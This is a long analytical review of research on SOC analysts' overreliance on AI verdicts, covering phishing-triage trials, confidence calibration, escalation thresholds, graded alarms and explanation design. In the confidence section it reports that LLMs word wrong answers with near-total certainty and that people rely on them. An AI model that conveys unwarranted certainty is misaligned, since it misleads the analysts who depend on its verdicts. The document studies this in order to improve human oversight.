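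On emails labelled "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdict could distinguish attacks from harmless emails almost as well as the control group, but they wanted stronger evidence before calling an email malicious. In terms of signal detection theory, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2, compared with about 1.3 for the control group, and their response criterion (c) was about 0.5, compared with about −0.3. These are rough estimates from group averages.

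### Where the productivity gain came from

In Bono's headline result, analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. For this figure, Bono assumes that the AI makes no mistakes and that analysts review only the emails it labels malicious. If the AI has 80% precision and recall and attacks make up 20% of emails, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the way the AI organised the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations, using the order-only group as the comparison to separate the two. The 83% figure depends on analysts skipping every email labelled "not malicious". In the trial, all three groups judged all 25 emails, so Bono calculated afterwards what would have happened with a shorter queue. Under other assumptions about the AI's accuracy and the proportion of attacks, the share credited to the shorter queue ranged from 78% to 87%.

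Without that shortcut, the AI saved little time. The verdict group took about 50 minutes over the full queue and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The verdict group did divide its time differently, spending about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email compared with the control group's 1.9. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.)

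Bono takes the extra time as evidence that analysts investigated the AI's "malicious" verdicts rather than simply approving them. This may be right, but position in the queue could also explain the extra time. The verdict group saw most of its malicious emails among the first five, when people were fresh and still learning the task, while the control group saw them throughout the queue.

### How far to trust the result

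The trial's strengths are that it used working analysts, real emails and random assignment, and measured behaviour when the AI was wrong. Its main weakness for studying overreliance is that each queue contained only one planted miss. The comparison therefore rests on about 26 of 56 AI-assisted analysts missing the attack, against nine of 52 in the other group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 29-point gap runs from 12 to 46 points. The AI-assisted analysts very likely missed more of these attacks, but how many more is much less clear.

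The result for false "malicious" verdicts is even weaker. The six-point difference has an interval from about −13 to 25 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Bono's summary reports that analysts did not automatically accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts, but it omits how often they accepted false "not malicious" ones.

If the difference between the two kinds of error is real, it could have several explanations. It fits Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, because a "malicious" verdict gives the analyst something to look for, while a "not malicious" verdict is much like an alarm staying silent. But the analysts also had a good reason to treat the verdicts differently, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were more often correct.

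The order of the emails also makes the two groups harder to compare. In the verdict group, the planted miss always came between the sixth and 25th positions, among 19 harmless emails, while in the control group it could appear anywhere. Analysts in the verdict group may have been more tired when they reached it, or have come to expect harmless emails after a long run of them. Either could raise the miss rate even if the verdict had no influence.

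The order-only group's error rates could settle this question, since that group saw the same sequence without verdicts. If its analysts also missed nearly half of the planted attacks, the order would explain the gap, while a miss rate of about 17% would point to the verdicts and explanations. Bono does not report these rates, and the appendix gives only the group members' experience and the screen they saw. Until the rates are available, the 29-point gap measures the combined effect of the AI's order, verdict and explanation.

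Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Bono's borrowed explanations were generic enough to avoid obvious contradictions, while an AI's explanation for a natural error might include a detail that an analyst could check and find false. On the other hand, a real AI may make its mistakes on emails that also fool people. The AI had originally recognised the planted attacks, and most analysts could recognise them too.

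Microsoft has a commercial interest in the outcome, though it is not obvious which way this would bias the finding on missed attacks. The finding reflects poorly on analysts using the product, but it supports the product's existing policy of closing emails it labels "not malicious" without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that this policy should stay because people add little when they review these emails.

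### What showing a "benign" verdict costs

Showing analysts the AI's verdict leads them to miss some attacks but also prevents many false escalations. Whether it is worth showing depends on how these errors compare in number and seriousness. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, close to the share in Microsoft's collection. The AI has 80% precision and recall, and an analyst reviews every email.

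Of the 120 attacks, the AI correctly labels 96 as malicious and misses 24. It also labels 24 harmless emails as malicious, which gives it 80% precision (96 out of 120). The remaining 880 emails get a "benign" verdict. Of these, 856 are harmless and 24 are attacks. Applying the error rates from the trial gives these results for the 880 emails:

| | Without the verdict | With the verdict | Difference |
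|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails wrongly escalated | 300 | 120 | 180 fewer |
| Attacks missed | 4 | 11 | 7 more |

Showing the verdict therefore avoids about 26 false escalations for each additional missed attack, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 26 false escalations. If a colleague needed 15 minutes to clear up each false escalation, 26 of them would take six and a half hours. On these figures, a SOC that expects a missed phishing email to do more harm than losing six and a half hours of work would do better to hide the "benign" verdict and accept the extra work.

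This break-even point could be anywhere from about 16 to 60 false escalations, based on the confidence interval for the gap in missed attacks and with the other figures unchanged. It also depends on how many attacks the AI misses. If the AI missed 48 of the 120 attacks and kept the same precision, showing the verdict would add about 14 misses, and the break-even point would fall to about 13 false escalations.

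Rarer attacks would instead raise the break-even point. If only 1% of emails were malicious, an AI with the same precision and recall would clear 988 harmless emails and two attacks. Showing analysts its verdicts would prevent about 207 false escalations and add about 0.6 missed attacks, putting the break-even point above 350. This calculation assumes that analysts' error rates stay the same, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful.

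The example also depends on an unusually high rate of false escalations. Analysts in the control group flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the AI would have cleared, possibly because the scoring encouraged it. Correctly flagging an attack earned four points and correctly clearing a harmless email earned one, so it made sense to flag any email with more than a 20% chance of being malicious. If analysts escalated less freely, the AI's verdict would prevent fewer false escalations and its benefit would be smaller.

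Following the AI's verdict was a good strategy under the trial's scoring. In an average queue, seeing the "not malicious" verdicts helped analysts judge about four more harmless emails correctly, which earned them four points. It also led them to miss 0.29 more attacks, which lost them 1.2 points. An analyst can therefore overrely on the AI in one case while still using it sensibly by the standards of whoever is paying for the work. Those standards are wrong for a SOC if a missed attack would cost the company far more than four times as much as a false escalation.

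### A benchmark without a known AI error

A larger set of favourable figures comes from *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), which reports a study by the Alliance, a non-profit industry body, and the vendor Dropzone AI. In July and August 2025, the study randomly assigned 148 security practitioners to investigate two alerts with either Dropzone's AI or ordinary tools. One alert concerned access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service, and the other a series of failed logins to Microsoft's identity system. *Beyond the Hype* presents the results as evidence that AI makes analysts faster and more accurate.

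Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports that participants with the AI took an average of 58 minutes on the first alert and 30 on the second, while those without it took 105 and 78. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of the AI group and 68% of the manual group correctly decided whether the first alert needed further action. For the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%.

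According to the same article, researchers scored the completeness of each investigation against seven steps taken from experts' model answers. Completeness fell by 29% between the first and second alerts in the manual group, but by only 16% in the AI group. The Alliance interprets the AI group's smaller drop as resistance to fatigue. But the two alerts also differed in content, so some of the drop in both groups may reflect the second task rather than tiredness.

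The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain, because Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group's accuracy as 86% and 81%. With those figures, the AI's advantage would be 11 and 4 percentage points instead of 29 and 22. Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study, while the Alliance says the company supported the project but had no influence over its content.

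None of these accounts mentions Dropzone's AI reaching a wrong conclusion, which is the important case for studying overreliance. The study's stated focus was investigations where "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", which suggests that agreeing with a correct AI would often have been enough. If the AI was right about both alerts, a participant who copied its answers without reading the evidence would have received full marks for accuracy. The 15% of AI users who got the second alert wrong may have rejected good advice, misunderstood it or followed a flawed investigation, but the published figures don't show which.

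Both groups of participants rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of four, and Virtualization Review infers from this that the gains did not come from overreliance. But people who wrongly accept an AI's answer can be just as confident as those who check it, so similar ratings are weak evidence about reliance. A third alert with a plausible but wrong AI investigation would have tested this directly. Without one, the benchmark is evidence of what analysts gain from good AI work, and Bono's trial is much better evidence of what happens when the AI is wrong.

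### Who follows wrong advice more often

Average error rates may hide large differences between people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. An AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

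Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the public. (The rates in the paper's summary statistics are higher, 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.) Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to either group, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

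Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their military education and training in AI may be responsible. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the groups differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public did, so attitudes again failed to predict behaviour.

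Pathologists give a better idea of how experts behave in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI at least two weeks later, so they were less likely to defend an answer they had just given. Both times, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

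The AI improved the specialists' performance overall but also led them to replace correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6% and 11%. Some of these reversals may have been unrelated to the AI, since experts who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made them more serious, because the final estimates ended up further from the truth. When the specialists were rushed, they also moved closer to the AI's figure in general. For numerical answers like these, researchers often measure the pull of advice as follows:

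weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst rates an alert's severity at 40, the AI suggests 80, and the analyst settles on 60, the weight of advice is 0.5. A severity score could therefore influence an analyst considerably without reversing a yes-or-no decision, and a SOC that records only final verdicts would miss that influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the specialist's own first estimate.

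More experienced specialists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an analyst's confidence after reading the AI's verdict doesn't reliably show whether the analyst has checked it.

There is far less evidence that personality matters. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave six security tasks to two focus groups of master's students, 11 working alone and ten using an LLM. They also measured resilience, the ability to recover from stress, with a six-item questionnaire. The LLM helped with some tasks, such as recognising a harmless email, which 88% of its users did, compared with 18% of the students working alone. Pekaric and colleagues report that less resilient students were more prone to automation bias and that more resilient ones used the LLM better.

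A SOC should not select or train analysts on this basis. The groups were tiny, and the students who used the LLM hardly differed in resilience. Their scores averaged 17.9 on a scale from 6 to 30, with a standard deviation of only 0.88.

There is better evidence that skill at the task protects people against wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis cite studies in which people without relevant expertise relied more on AI, especially when the task was complex. But senior analysts are not always more skilled. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than their more experienced colleagues, after adjusting for trial group. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. He does not report whether this practice also made them harder to mislead.

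## Showing the AI's confidence

A "benign" verdict alone looks the same whether the AI found nothing suspicious or came close to calling the alert malicious. Showing the AI's confidence could help analysts tell these cases apart and spend their time checking the doubtful ones. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate and analysts know at which scores to escalate an alert.

### From a model's score to a probability

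Most detection models compute a number before they produce a verdict. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of an alert, such as the amount of data a machine sent, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A random forest combines many decision trees, so a score of 0.7 may mean that 70% of the trees voted "malicious". An LLM can include a confidence percentage in its answer. Software can also derive a score from the probabilities the LLM assigned to its words, or from how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question.

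These numbers can be read as the probability of an attack only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alerts scored 70% are attacks, for example. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous on a SOC screen. It can mean the chance that an alert is malicious or the chance that the verdict is right. An alert with a 5% chance of being malicious could be labeled "5% likely malicious" or "benign, 95% confidence". The two labels are equivalent, but the second gives an analyst less reason to look further.

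A SOC can test calibration by scoring alerts with known answers and grouping them by score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 alerts:

| Average score | Alerts | Attacks | Actual share of attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 72 | 12% | 9 points |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0 points |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 15 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots each group's actual share of attacks against its average score. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the two highest-scoring groups fall below the diagonal and the lowest-scoring group lies above it. The model is overconfident in both directions because its scores are too close to 0% and 100%.

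Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number:

ECE = sum over all groups of (alerts in group ÷ all alerts) × |average score − actual share of attacks|

For the table, this gives 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.4 percentage points. A low ECE does not make a model useful, since a model that gave every alert the base rate as its score would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone decide which alert to open. ECE also gives larger groups more weight, so when most alerts in a queue have low scores, it can hide serious errors among the few with high scores.

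Two common methods correct the scores without changing the detection model. Both learn the correction from alerts with known answers that the model did not see in training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × score + b)))

Platt scaling chooses a and b so that the probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible. It needs few examples because it estimates only two values, but it can't correct errors that don't follow this shape. Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. Suppose two groups contain the same number of alerts. In the group scored 40%, 30% of alerts were attacks, but in the group scored 50%, only 20% were. Isotonic regression would merge the groups and give both a probability of 25%. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but more likely to fit chance patterns when there are few examples.

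Neither method improves the model's ranking of alerts, since a higher raw score never leads to a lower calibrated one (as long as a is positive). Calibration matters when a person reads the score or a SOC compares it with a fixed threshold.

The correction also depends on the base rate. Suppose a SOC calibrates its model on a test set in which half of the alerts are attacks, and the model gives an alert a 70% chance of being an attack, or odds of 7 to 3. If only 1% of alerts in the live queue are attacks, the odds for the same alert fall to 7 to 297, a probability of about 2.3%. The SOC therefore needs to calibrate the model on alerts that resemble the live queue, and recalibrate it when the mix of alerts changes.

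### When to escalate

The escalation threshold is the score at or above which an alert goes to investigation. It depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an alert is malicious, C_FN the cost of missing an attack (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of escalating a harmless alert (a false positive). Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is the better choice when

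(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An alert shown as "12% likely malicious" should therefore be investigated. Closing it has an expected loss of 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, while escalating it has an expected loss of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88. An analyst who correctly reads 12% as "probably harmless" should still not close the alert.

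The threshold would be 50% if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, and about 1% if a miss were 100 times as bad. The same formula gives the 20% threshold implied by the scoring in Microsoft's phishing trial.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that someone has time to investigate every escalated alert. When analysts are already busy, each false escalation also delays other work, which raises C_FP and therefore the threshold. Costs differ between machines, so a SOC might investigate a 3% risk on a server with customer data but ignore the same risk on a test machine.

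Poor calibration can lead to the wrong decision even when the threshold is right. In the table above, the 600 alerts with an average score of 3% seem safe to close under the 9% threshold, but 12% of them are attacks. Closing them all would miss 72 attacks, at a cost of 720, while escalating them all would create 528 false escalations, at a cost of 528. If the screen had shown 12%, escalating them would have been the right choice under the same threshold.

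The same probability can appear on screen as a number, a bar, a colour or a band such as "low", "medium" or "high". A number keeps the most information, but the analyst has to remember the threshold for investigating. A bar is quicker to read, but one that is 12% full may look safe, and so may a green label. If the "low" band runs from 0% to 30%, the 12% alert gets the same label as one at 1%. Designers could show the 9% threshold by marking it on the bar or starting a band called "investigate" there.

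### A simulation of three displays

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the effect of linking the display to the costs. They trained a logistic regression model and a random forest on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, and treated each test record as an alert. A fixed rule took the analyst's place in each of three conditions:

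- The baseline display shows only a label, and the simulated analyst escalates at a raw score of 0.5 or more.
- The "misaligned" display shows the raw score, and the simulated analyst escalates at 0.7 or more.
- The "aligned" display shows a calibrated score, an uncertainty label and a recommendation. The simulated analyst escalates at 0.0909 or more, the threshold for a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm.

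Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrated the logistic regression with Platt scaling and the random forest with isotonic regression. The table shows the errors and their weighted total, in which each miss counts as ten and each false escalation as one.

| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
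| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned display reduced the cost relative to the baseline by 83% with logistic regression and 93% with the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir found the same advantage when a miss cost five to 20 times as much as a false alarm. They conclude that interface design can matter as much as the model's performance.

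The simulation can't support that conclusion, because no people took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see raw scores would wait for a score of 70% before escalating. The simulation doesn't model how a display looks or whether anyone understands it, so the results only compare thresholds. Chowdhury and Tanvir also scored the conditions with the same costs they had used to derive the 9% threshold, which gave that threshold a built-in advantage.

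It is also unclear how much calibration contributed, because the aligned condition changed both the scores and the threshold. A run with raw scores and the 9% threshold would have separated the two effects. The misaligned display caused harm with only one of the models. With the random forest, the higher threshold added 109 misses but removed 4,353 false escalations, so its cost was slightly lower than the baseline's.

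The aligned display has a safety rule that can never take effect. It labels scores from 0.45 to 0.55 "high uncertainty" and escalates those alerts even if they fall below the threshold, but the threshold is 0.09, so all of them already qualify for escalation. The rule could matter only if a miss were less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

The uncertainty labels could also mislead analysts because they are centred on 50%. An alert at 9% is right on the border between closing and escalating, but it would be labelled "low uncertainty", which an analyst might take as a reason to close it. Centring the labels on the escalation threshold would fix this.

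The test data also made a low threshold look unusually good, because attacks were common. The random forest caught 27,323 more attacks in the aligned condition than in the baseline, with only 5,973 more false escalations. In a live queue where one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, there would be far more false escalations for each additional attack caught. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a follow-up in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with each display. It could test whether people who see raw scores actually wait for 70% before escalating.

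### What people do with graded alarms

Experiments on likelihood alarm systems show how people respond to bands of confidence. These systems grade alerts by how likely a threat is, such as a red alarm for a probable threat and an amber warning for a possible one. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a three-stage system (green, amber and red) with a binary alarm (green and red). Their 60 participants did arithmetic while repairing faulty containers in the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's earlier experiments.

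Both systems flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers, and 29 of those 68 were faulty. Half of the participants had no way to check an alert before acting on it. They responded as follows:

| System | Alert level | Alerts per 100 containers | Precision | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 67% |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 99% |
| Three-stage | Amber | 52 | 29% | 31% |

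People with the graded alarm made significantly fewer wrong decisions, and the response rates suggest that this was because they made fewer needless repairs. Participants had no other evidence, so they presumably acted on true and false alerts of the same level equally often. If so, both groups would have repaired about 19 of the 29 flagged faulty containers, but the graded alarm would have cut needless repairs from about 26 to 13.

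This was an improvement in the experiment, where both mistakes carried a two-point penalty. It would matter much less if the penalty for a miss were ten times that for a false alarm. Both groups' errors on flagged containers would then add up to a penalty of about 120, compared with only 39 for acting on every alert. Even the amber warnings, at 29% precision, would be well above the 9% threshold for acting. A "medium" label can therefore lead people to dismiss alerts that deserve investigation.

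The other half of the participants could check the evidence before deciding, and this removed the graded alarm's advantage in accuracy. Those with the binary alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the amber warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the rest without checking. Both groups made few mistakes. In this setting, the graded alarm helped people decide what to check, which left them more time for the arithmetic, and they did better at it than the binary alarm group.

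That advantage may disappear when checking takes more effort. In two further studies, reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made the evidence harder to access and found that likelihood alarms had no benefit over binary ones. Changing the proportions of the alert types made no difference. Likelihood alarms may therefore not help in SOCs, where checks are slow.

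Adding more warning levels can also lead people to ignore the lowest one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students a binary, three-stage or four-stage alarm and no way to check the alerts. The four-stage system split the warnings into amber, of which 50% were real, and yellow, of which 18% were real. Its users made the fewest wrong decisions, but again because they made fewer needless repairs, and none of the systems significantly reduced misses. On average, users of the four-stage system acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow ones. They treated yellow almost like green, although about six of the yellow warnings were real.

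Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this explanation in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a stricter binary alarm. It sounded only for cases that the four-stage system would mark amber or red, so 69% of its alarms were real. It stayed silent for about seven of every 30 faulty containers, compared with one for the other systems. Yet its users missed the fewest faults overall, because they followed its alarms consistently while people with the other systems ignored many alerts.

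SOCs should be careful about copying the stricter alarm. Participants in the experiment couldn't check alerts, and high precision was possible because 30% of the containers were faulty. When attacks are very rare, a detector may have to miss many of them for most of its alarms to be true. Analysts who can examine the evidence may also find some real attacks among weak alerts, but only if the system shows them those alerts.

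Graded alerts do not always improve accuracy. In a traffic experiment with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from using three alert levels instead of two. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the three-level alert was a true likelihood alarm, because its levels reflected the distance between aircraft.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Researchers often study miscalibrated scores using simulated AI systems whose accuracy they control. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, a calibrated assistant receives a random confidence score between 50% and 95% and gives the right answer with that probability. An overconfident version is right less often than its score implies. When it shows 90%, it would be right about 77% of the time on average.

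Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI's displayed confidence does not match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 participants chose which of three cities each photograph showed. They then saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence score and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

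The misuse rate, which measures how far people adopted wrong advice, was 41% when the AI was overconfident by ten points and 28% when it was calibrated. Participants with the underconfident AI rejected correct advice more often. Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident one.

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33%. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a SOC that asked analysts whether they trusted the scores would probably not have found the error.

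In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each answer during practice. About three-quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI adopted less wrong advice. But they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more correct advice, so overall results did not improve significantly. Correcting the confidence scores seems safer than warning people that they are miscalibrated.

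A displayed score can also change how confident people feel about their own answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Their confidence differed less between correct and incorrect advice, by about 0.14 points.

Unlike some other studies, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people answering questions with AI help switched to the AI's answer. The confidence score's influence depended on the quality of the explanation. Studies that show people little besides a confidence percentage may therefore overstate the score's influence in a SOC, where analysts also see logs and written reasoning.

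### Learning to correct the scores

People can learn to adjust for miscalibrated scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and a confidence score. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful information.

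The AI was right half the time in every group. With the standard scores, its right answers typically had a confidence of about 73% and its wrong ones about 27%. The overconfident AI typically showed 88% when right and 50% when wrong, so participants needed to learn to distrust scores below about 75%. A fourth group saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
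|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence scores were much harder for participants, and 44% of the group that saw them failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

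Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the displayed confidence, c, into their own belief that the AI is right, v:

ln[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. The average starting values were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A person with these values would treat a displayed 50% as about 65%, and a displayed 10% as about 29%. After each trial, the model compares v with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. A confident wrong answer therefore changes the person's beliefs more than a wrong answer they already doubted.

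SOC analysts rarely get this kind of training. Participants in the experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes and learned of every one. If the AI wrongly clears one attack in every 10,000 "benign" verdicts, an analyst would have to review about 250,000 of those verdicts to see as many errors, and someone would have to discover each error. The experiment's scores were also unusually informative. An ideal observer using only the score could have judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time. Without deliberate feedback, analysts have little chance of learning to make the same correction.

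### Confidence in written investigations

An AI-written investigation can contain many claims, and a single score does not show which of them are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays with 192 people answering difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same eight answers from an LLM, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it in different forms:

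- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the LLM had estimated itself
- a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading on individual words, darker where the LLM had given the word a lower probability

The shaded words made people agree with the LLM more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The argument diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

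These results suggest that people may read detailed uncertainty information instead of checking the AI's output. In a SOC, an analyst might study a diagram of the AI's reasoning without opening the logs behind it. The shading also shows how predictable each word was to the LLM, not whether the claim is true, so a false statement could contain no dark red words.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. Villavicencio and colleagues used a different calculation and a different visual design for each display, so the format may have mattered as much as the detail. The participants were also laypeople facing questions they could not easily answer, while a security analyst would know more about the task.

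LLMs also convey confidence through their wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions and include an expression of certainty or doubt. In English, about 11% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near-total certainty were wrong. For two smaller models, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, the figures were 36% and 38%.

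In a separate test, bilingual participants saw a trivia question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. In English, they relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time. Rathi and colleagues multiplied this by GPT-4o's error rate to estimate the risk that someone would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer:

0.66 × 0.11 ≈ 7%

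For the smaller models, the estimates were about 24% and 25%. These figures are rough because the errors and the reliance came from different questions, and people had only the wording to judge by. Newer models may have very different error rates. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) still treats overconfidence as an established finding, but it cites research from 2024.

Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain answers than on ones that express certainty, so leaving out such expressions does not make an answer seem tentative. People were also more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English, which could affect SOCs that work in several languages. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty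 did.

The closest evidence from security work is Malamas and Koutras's *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (2026). Participants, some of them professional analysts, triaged a series of simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Malamas and Koutras report that participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and that runs of high-confidence recommendations sped up their shift towards accepting advice automatically. Participants who met misleading advice early often stayed sceptical, even when the AI later performed well.

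These findings are consistent with the other experiments but add little support for them. Malamas and Koutras give neither the number of participants nor the size of any effect. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour. If so, the effect of frequent high-confidence recommendations is hard to separate from the effects of practice or fatigue. A stronger test would randomly assign analysts to see many or few high-confidence scores on otherwise identical alerts.

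## Giving explanations and evidence that analysts can check

A well-calibrated confidence score can help analysts decide which alerts to recheck, and explanations are meant to show them what to check. The interface may list the features that influenced the AI's verdict, describe its reasoning in prose, or link to the log entries behind the verdict. These explanations reduce overreliance only if checking them takes less effort than investigating the alert from scratch. Otherwise analysts may skip the check, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing.

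### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, L the loss from following a wrong verdict and k the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when

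q × L > k

Suppose an analyst expects one verdict in 20 to be wrong, and each wrong verdict to add 100 minutes of later work. Checking a verdict is then worth at most five minutes. If redoing the investigation takes 20 minutes and working through a long written explanation takes 15, neither is worth doing. A link to the decisive log entry, which takes two minutes to read, makes checking worthwhile. The link would change little for an alert that takes three minutes to investigate, because redoing that investigation would already be worthwhile.

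When errors are rare, even quick checks are hard to justify. If one "benign" verdict in 10,000 is wrong, a two-minute check is worthwhile only if missing an attack is worse than losing 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, of work. A serious breach could easily do a company more harm than that, but an analyst with a growing queue feels the two minutes much more directly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. In the main task, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

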